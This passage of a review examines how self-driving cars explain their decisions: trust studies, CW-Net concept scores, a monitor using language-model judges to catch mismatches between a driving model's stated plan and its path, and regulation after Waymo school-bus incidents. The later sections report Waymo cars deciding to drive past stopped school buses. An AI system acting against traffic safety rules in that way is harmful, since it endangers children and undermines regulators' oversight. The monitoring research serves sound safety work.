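A wrong reason can damage trust even if the car drives perfectly. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed this with 232 people who watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw nine scenes, and saw each scene with three different explanations. The driving was identical every time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the three versions were:

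- "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" (both parts right)
- "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" (right action, wrong reason)
- "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" (both parts wrong).

Participants rated their comfort, satisfaction and confidence from 0 to 10, and chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control.

| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Chose to rely on it | Satisfaction with the explanation | Confidence in the driving |
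|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 4.59 | 36.5% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.48 | 24.3% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Both parts wrong | 2.71 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

A wrong reason alone cut satisfaction by half. It also lowered confidence in the driving by about a point and a half, which surprised the researchers because the driving had not changed. A wrong action statement made things worse, especially if acting on it would have caused a crash.

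However, nobody in the experiment heard the action alone or nothing at all, so the study can't show that a wrong reason is worse than no reason. If people who heard only "Braking" had rated their confidence at 3, even an unreliable reason might be worth giving, but if they had rated it at 5, the car would do better to leave the reason out. A developer whose software sometimes confuses pedestrians with cyclists needs this comparison to decide whether the car should state its reasons.

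The setup probably exaggerates the effect of errors too. People who watch the same braking manoeuvre three times with different explanations will naturally concentrate on the explanations, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have made accuracy more prominent. Passengers usually hear one explanation, often while doing something else. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles did not change overall between the start and the end of the experiment, although they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well.

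Whether participants were wrong to lose confidence depends on which software produced the explanation. If the perception software that guides the braking also produces the text, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence of a weakness that might matter at the next crossing. The same error from a separate captioning model is little evidence about the driving. Participants could not tell which kind of software produced the text, and most passengers couldn't either.

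### How specific the reason should be

One way to avoid giving wrong reasons is to give vague ones. *A Transparency Paradox?* tested this with 39 people, who each took three rides of about four minutes in virtual reality. On one ride, the explanations were vague. They referred to pedestrians as "road users", to anything from a bicycle to a car as a "vehicle", and to a red light as a "traffic sign". On the other two rides, the explanations were specific and exposed the perception system's mistakes, such as calling a car a van. None of the mistakes affected the driving.

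| Ride | Messages with visible errors | Perceived safety (1 to 7) | Anxiety (1 to 7) | Felt like taking over (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The researchers expected people to feel safer when vague wording hid the errors, but people felt just as safe with specific explanations that contained a single mistake. When half the messages were wrong, anxiety was reliably higher than on either of the other rides. Perceived safety was also lower, but reliably so only in comparison with the specific ride that had one mistake. All three rides included reasons, so the study compares ways of wording a reason and doesn't test the effect of giving one.

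Vague wording has a drawback that these averages don't show. If the software's error rate rose from 5% to 50%, the vague messages would sound the same, and passengers would have no reason to become more cautious. Passengers' ratings did respond to the errors when the messages were specific.

A sensible compromise is to make explanations as specific as the software can reliably be. If it detects people well but often confuses pedestrians with cyclists, "Stopping because somebody is crossing" avoids the error in the Kaufman example and still makes clear that the car is stopping for the person rather than the double-parked van. That is enough for passengers, but an engineer would want the original label, even when it is wrong.

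### Whether an empty "because" works as well

People might trust a car more just because it gives a reason, whatever the reason is. The idea goes back to a photocopier experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked people who were about to make copies to let them go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or a "placebic" one, "because I have to make copies", which adds no information. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large otherwise.

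| People who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 16 |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 10 of 24 |

The placebic reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. The experiment had been cited 1,514 times by early 2024, according to *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), but the small-favour result comes from only 46 people. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) used the same method in a partial replication. In its first study, of 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, which suggests that people pay some attention to a reason's content.

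Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group of ten got no explanations. Another got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third got real ones, which described how the app used the details and how certain it was.

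Only two people in the first group agreed with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the third. The explanations may also have affected what people did. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although, according to the scenario, the mother liked salad least. Nobody chose it without an explanation, but four people in each of the other groups did. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and all the participants had a background in IT. Still, it would be worrying if an empty explanation led people to go along with a questionable decision by a self-driving car.

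Other experiments found the opposite. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, studied "bogus explanations", which are plausible but not faithful. People received an AI's advice on whether a song had been a winner or a loser in the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed it when it came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them. Kaufman and colleagues found a similar loss of confidence.

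These results could all be correct. People may accept an empty reason when they have little at stake and no strong opinion, and resist a poor one when they can see that something is wrong with it. If so, "The car is stopping because it has to stop here" might satisfy a passenger during a gentle stop but not after a near-crash, though none of these studies tested this.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones as well as with silence. None of the driving experiments above did this. The one by Koo and colleagues comes closest, because its message "Car is braking" provides a voice without a reason. Acceptance rose when the car gave a reason, so the voice alone can't explain the result. The word "because" can't explain it either, since the message that gave the reason, "Obstacle ahead", doesn't contain it. The content probably mattered in that experiment,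 but a placebic message would have been a better test.

### When explanations become too much

In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang reports a simulator study of 39 people in which drivers preferred getting more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards. Koo and colleagues suspect that hearing both the action and the reason can similarly overload drivers, who have to take in the state of the car and the state of the road at once. In their experiment, however, drivers who heard the longer message felt worse but drove better. It would therefore be unwise to judge how safe an explanation is by how comfortable drivers are with it.

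Instead of shortening each message, a car can speak less often. In the virtual-reality study by Hamid and colleagues, a voice that announced every event and a selective voice received almost identical trust ratings, 4.95 and 4.96 out of 7, even though the selective one interrupted people much less. When the car yielded to a pedestrian, trust was 5.29 with the announcement and 4.63 with silence, but the difference was not reliable. Both voices used the same wording, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of stating a reason. Participants were rating their trust in the decision to speak or stay silent, which is not quite the same as trust in the car.

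Average trust in the two voices was equal, but people who already trusted automated vehicles before the study tended to trust the selective voice more, while those who didn't tended to trust the constant one more (a correlation of 0.72). A nervous first-time passenger may want to hear about every pedestrian and a daily commuter may not, so the same default may not suit both.

Hamid and colleagues also found that some messages can be delayed. When the drop-off point was blocked and the passenger was watching a video, participants considered an announcement 20 seconds later more appropriate than an immediate one (5.00 against 4.05), and about as useful. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely." This is consistent with the advice to explain before acting, because a blocked drop-off point still matters 20 seconds later, while a pedestrian at a crossing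 has probably gone by then.

Evidence from outside driving supports adapting explanations to the person. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), giving people supporting explanations only when their trust in an AI assistant was low reduced cases of wrongly ignoring its advice by 13% to 31%. Giving explanations all the time was less effective, and in one task it made people with low trust ignore good advice more often. A car would first have to estimate how much the passenger trusts it, which is hard because a passenger who stares at the road may be anxious or may just like the view.

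### More trust and better-calibrated trust

Higher trust is an improvement only if the car is trustworthy. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually test calibration by varying how trustworthy the system is and measuring how much people rely on it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that a rating of overall trust can't show whether trust matches what the system can do.

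For a car that often misses people behind a van, researchers could record how often supervising drivers keep a foot over the brake at an open kerb and near a van. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Message | Foot over the brake, open kerb | Foot over the brake, near a van | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slowing down." | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| "Slowing down because a pedestrian is waiting." | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
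| "Slowing down because a van is blocking the view." | 15% | 75% | 60 points |

Drivers who hear about the pedestrian rely on the car most and would probably give it the highest trust ratings. But they are nearly as relaxed beside the van, where the car is unreliable, as they are at the open kerb. The third message produces less trust overall but much better calibration, because it draws attention to the situation where the car needs help. Its reason would also have to be true, because drivers would soon learn to ignore a warning that the car gave at every crossing.

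None of the driving experiments above included a test like this. Koo and colleagues describe no occasions when the automatic braking failed. In the Kaufman study, the car always drove well, and participants only stated what they would prefer to do. *A Transparency Paradox?* varied the errors in the explanations but not the quality of the driving, and its passengers couldn't take over. These experiments all used simulators or videos. The on-road trial in which a safety driver blamed a traffic cone for a car's repeated stops was more about understanding the car than trusting it.

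The HEADD raters judged whether each explanation would help them decide when to trust the car, and their answers were nearly the same for causes as for purposes. Nobody tested whether the explanations actually helped. So there is little basis for expecting either a cause ("because a pedestrian is waiting") or a purpose ("to let the pedestrian cross") to calibrate trust better.

Research on other AI systems gives some reason for pessimism. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to expect explanations to calibrate trust. It cites an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging their content. When the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper recommends making users stop and check, for example by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong. That could work for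 a remote operator with a stationary car, but a driver two seconds from a crossing would hardly have time.

The driving experiments look more encouraging because people reacted to wrong explanations, but they could see those errors. Participants who heard "a cyclist is crossing" could see a pedestrian. If the car had stopped for the double-parked van but announced "A pedestrian is waiting", they would probably have trusted it more. Neither Kaufman and colleagues nor *A Transparency Paradox?* tested an explanation that described the street correctly but gave the wrong reason for the car's decision.

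## What stated reasons add to oversight

Believing a false reason usually does a passenger little harm, because passengers rarely have a decision to make. Supervising drivers, remote operators, investigators and regulators do make decisions, and each group needs different information from an explanation.

### What each overseer has to decide

| Overseer | Decision | Most useful content | Example at the crossing |
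|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Whether to take over | The next action and its cause, in advance | "Stopping for a pedestrian", when the kerb is empty |
| Remote operator | What the car is stuck on and how to free it | The cause that still applies | "Waiting for the van to move" |
| Investigator | Which component failed | What the software detected, predicted and preferred | "Pedestrian detected, expected to wait" |
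| Regulator | Whether the failure will recur in other cars | Reasons in the same form for every event | "Wrong prediction" in 12 of 15 reports |

A supervising driver has only seconds to respond, so a reason helps most when it arrives early and conflicts with what the driver can see. The driver also needs to be told the car's action. In Koo and colleagues' braking experiment, people kept to the road better when told both the action and the reason than when told only the action.

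A remote operator has more time but may join late, when the original cause of the stop has already gone.

Suppose the car had driven over the crossing as the pedestrian stepped out, and an investigator had to find the cause. The detector may have missed the pedestrian, the prediction software may have forecast that the pedestrian would wait, or the planner may have ranked keeping up with traffic above yielding. A video of the street would look the same in all three cases, but each would need a different repair.

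Regulators compare many events, so a single well-written explanation is of little use to them. Reasons chosen from a short standard list are easier to count than reasons written as free text.

### Correcting a safety driver's beliefs

Researchers at MIT and Motional tested whether stated reasons help a supervisor in a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes their system, the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), which they added to an experimental Motional planner.

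That planner scores 146 possible paths by how closely each resembles human driving and follows the one with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the last step of the scoring. For each path, it estimates the probability of several concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and calculates the score from those probabilities alone. The concepts therefore affect the choice of path, unlike a caption that a separate program adds afterwards. In simulation, the car drove almost exactly as well with CW-Net as with the original planner.

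The road tests took place on a closed course or private lot with an experienced safety driver. A dashboard screen displayed the concepts as percentages, beside a map of detected objects and the planned path. Three events stood out:

| What the car did | What the driver believed | What the screen displayed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped repeatedly just before a pick-up and drop-off zone | The zone was the cause | A high score for "close to another vehicle" | Once the driver had moved the car away from the parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on |
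| Stopped beside a traffic cone | The cone was the cause | A peak in "approaching stopped vehicle", with no vehicle there | The car stopped in the same place without the cone |
| Stopped safely for a cyclist every time | The car was responding to the cyclist as it should | Less than 1% for "close to cyclist" | The planner had ignored the cyclist, and backup rules had stopped the car |

The cyclist is the most important case for oversight because the car's behaviour gave no sign of trouble. Its perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose paths that would have led to a collision. The driver noticed the low score and gradually began to engage self-driving from lower speeds, which was the right response. A captioning model that generated "Stopping for a cyclist" would have described the street correctly but probably made the driver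 less careful.

The pick-up zone test is weaker evidence. The original planner drove the car while a concept classifier ran alongside it, so the concepts didn't influence the driving. Moving the car away from the parked vehicles also changed its position relative to the zone, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations as cleanly as removing the cone did.

The names of the concepts are also unreliable. On held-out data, only 3% of the cases that CW-Net labelled "pedestrian" had one nearby, and only 20% of those it labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" were correct. A score can therefore contribute to the choice of path and still have a misleading name. At the crossing, "pedestrian: 80%" would reveal something about the planner but very little about whether anyone is at the kerb. The researchers argue, correctly, that such confusion helps engineers see which situations the planner can't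 tell apart, but a driver has to act on the label as it stands.

### Whether other people changed their minds

The researchers then recruited 120 US residents online and showed them videos of the three events. One group received CW-Net's explanation of each event. The other was told that "the car learned to drive from human expert demonstrations", which is true but doesn't explain the stop. This is close to the placebic control that Eiband and colleagues recommend.

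Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Agreement averaged 3.37 after CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 after the general statement, a very large difference (1.58 standard deviations). The effect was largest for the cyclist and smallest for the pick-up zone.

Participants had just read something that contradicted the driver's belief, and they did not have to predict what the car would do next, so the result mainly shows that they accepted what they read. In a fourth event, the car braked for no visible reason while the "approaching stopped vehicle" concept was active. The researchers later traced the braking to the component that proposes paths. CW-Net only ranks the proposals, so it can't explain a fault in them. The main results exclude this event, but the explanation reliably changed people's ratings there too, even though the concept it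 named had not caused the braking.

### Scores or sentences

The safety driver saw only percentages for eight or ten concepts, depending on the version. Online participants saw a "parsed explanation", which in the cone case was that the car had detected a stopped vehicle ahead. Neither test compared words with numbers. The study therefore supports telling a supervisor the cause, but it doesn't show whether a sentence is the best way to do so.

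The cyclist case suggests an advantage of scores. If a screen always lists "close to cyclist", the driver can see when that score is near zero. A sentence that names only the main cause would leave the cyclist out, and the driver would have to notice the omission. But a list of scores doesn't show which one mattered. If "pedestrian" and "close to another vehicle" are both high at the crossing, the driver still has to guess whether the pedestrian or the van was the reason.

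Reading ten percentages also takes the driver's attention off the road. The test car carried an engineer and a researcher as well as the driver, but ordinary cars do not. It seems reasonable to show the driver a short sentence and store the list of scores for engineers, though nobody in this study tried it.

CW-Net's concepts all describe conditions, such as being near a cyclist or at an intersection, rather than purposes. CW-Net therefore provides no evidence about whether stating a purpose, such as "to let the pedestrian cross", would help a supervisor.

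### Checking the stated plan while the car drives

Software could do some of this supervising by comparing a driving model's text with the path it plans. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, built a monitor that does this for Alpamayo 1.5. If the text is "Stop for the pedestrian" and the planned path only slows the car a little, the monitor should raise an alarm before the car reaches the crossing.

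Researchers collected 150 pairs of text and path from simulated scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. Before checking whether each text matched its path, reviewers judged the text alone. They counted it as reliable if the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe and the reasoning made sense. Of the 150 texts, 100 were reliable. Of the 50 that were not, 43 made a claim that the scene did not support, such as citing a car ahead that was in the next lane. Texts about keeping to a lane were mostly reliable (61 of 75), but only three of the eight about yielding were.

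Among the 100 reliable texts, people judged that the planned path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre in 26 cases. Yu and colleagues tried three ways of finding these automatically:

1. A rule-based monitor translates the text and the path into standard actions, such as "stop" or "turn left", and checks that they match.
2. A language model or similar judge reads the text alongside the path's coordinates and speeds, and scores how well they agree.
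3. A lane-aware monitor gives the same judge the path's position relative to the lane as well.

Because roads bend, a car's sideways movement needs to be judged relative to its lane. In one scene, the text described a nudge left round a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The lane curved right, and within it the car moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left.

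| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second. A car travelling at 8 metres per second would cover 30 metres while DeepSeek's model checked one plan. Jev, which chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text, is nearly fast enough but raises far more false alarms. Waiting for two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. With a small Qwen model as the judge, this raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88%, but cut the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

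A mismatch between the text and the planned path is some evidence of danger. Nine of the 100 planned paths were unsafe, and seven of those contradicted the text. With Claude as the judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven, along with 18 of the 91 safe paths. It missed the other two unsafe paths because they matched the text. It flagged seven of 15 unsafe plans in a separate set from hazardous scenes.

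Yielding is particularly hard to check. The monitor receives the car's own motion and the shape of the lane, but not the movements of other road users, so it can confirm that the car slows down but not that it gives way to a pedestrian.

The monitor tests the stated action, not the stated reason. "Stop because a pedestrian is waiting" and "Stop because a van is blocking the lane" should get the same result if the planned path ends before the crossing. In this experiment, people had already removed the texts with unsupported reasons, which a car on the road would have to do itself. A match between the text and the plan wouldn't make the reason faithful either, as the experiments on edited reasoning showed. The results are therefore better evidence for having the car state its plan than its reasons. Yu and colleagues ran their monitors on recorded plans, so nobody knows whether acting on the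 alarms would make driving safer.

### What companies must record and explain

In the United States, federal Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report facts about certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the software's reason for acting. In a January 2026 crash that resembles the running example, a Waymo vehicle hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later.

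If a car fails to yield but doesn't hit anybody, the order may not cover the incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened an investigation based on a media report and lists no reports from the manufacturer.

Once an investigation is open, NHTSA can ask for reasons. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency told Waymo to provide three kinds of evidence for each school-bus incident:

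- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it
- a synchronised display of the car's planned paths, its speed and the predicted movements of other road users
- "a brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to the collision or possible violation.

If the video and display did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. It could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day if it failed to respond properly.

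This is a legal demand for a rationale, but it applies to the company and comes after the event. Waymo's staff may write a faithful account from the planner's records or a post-hoc rationalisation, and outsiders often can't check which. NHTSA asked the same question about the Santa Monica crash, and the space for the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

Even the rules for recording data are unsettled for cars with a supervising driver. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called for requirements to record crash data after two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system.

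Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and each vehicle must have a system that stores safety-relevant data for oversight. UN News mentions no duty for the car to record a reason for each decision.

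CLEPA, the car-parts suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would needlessly raise costs. That is a fair objection to storing hours of video, but a much weaker one to storing a reason code of a few bytes.

European law also focuses on data. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires them to record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to make companies collect and share safety information, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. Neither law requires the car to explain an ordinary stop at a crossing.

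IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to requiring a rationale. It sets levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. One of the levels for users requires the system to briefly explain its most recent action when asked. A company can choose a lower level or ignore the standard, unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

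### Why Waymo cars drove past school buses

In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, several Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then set off too soon.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains why Waymo cars waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a waiting car sometimes judged that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and "reasoned that it should proceed" to get out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

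A later incident looked much the same from outside. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which took place in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

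| | Autumn 2025 | 12 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible on video | The car slows or stops for the bus, then leaves too soon | The car stops for the bus, then leaves too soon |
| Reason for leaving | The software judged that the car was in the way | The remote agent gave a wrong answer |
| Where the reason would be | The planner's internal records | The log of messages with the agent |
| Where to look for a remedy | Prediction and planning software | Remote assistance, and how far the car relies on it |

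In the January case, a stated reason would have added little, because the message log already contains it. The car's question identified exactly what the car was unsure about, but the agent still answered incorrectly, so a clear statement of the problem doesn't guarantee good oversight.

A recorded reason would have been more useful in the autumn. Cameras can show the stop arm and the moment the car set off, and a display of predicted movements might suggest that the car predicted the bus would move. An investigator would still have to infer that the car moved to get out of the way, which a recorded reason such as "Proceeding to avoid blocking the bus" would have made obvious.

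A stated cause, "because the car is blocking the bus", would have pointed to the mistaken judgement that followed the change in prediction. A stated purpose, "to get out of the way", would have pointed instead to the planner's priorities, since a car should stay stopped for a loading bus even if it is in the bus's way. Waymo's fix changed those priorities so that moving aside no longer outranked staying stopped.

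The reason had to come from the planner, because a captioning model given the same video might have generated "Proceeding because the bus has finished loading", and investigators would then have looked for a fault in how the car detects stop arms.

Waymo's own engineers identified the behaviour in October, within weeks of the first known event on 22 September, without needing an on-screen explanation. They finished updating the cars on 17 November. NHTSA knew less, and a week later Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, was asking Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it had developed or installed a fix. The recall report, which explained the car's reasoning, followed on 10 December, almost eight weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation. A standard reason attached to each incident could have shortened that delay if Waymo had been required to share it.

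The regulator now has to determine whether the failure has recurred. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA has opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents happened after the company said it had installed the fix everywhere. Reasons recorded at the time would help answer this question. If cars were still leaving to avoid blocking the bus, the fix had failed. If they were leaving because remote agents gave them wrong answers, the fix may have worked and Waymo has a different problem.

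Counting violations can't distinguish between these possibilities. St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation depends on somebody noticing the violation, and the first known event in 2025 did not lead to a citation.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported a later, similar case in which Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, partly because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The cars may have misread the signals, or another goal may again have taken priority over staying stopped, and the phrase "failed to stay stopped" fits both explanations.
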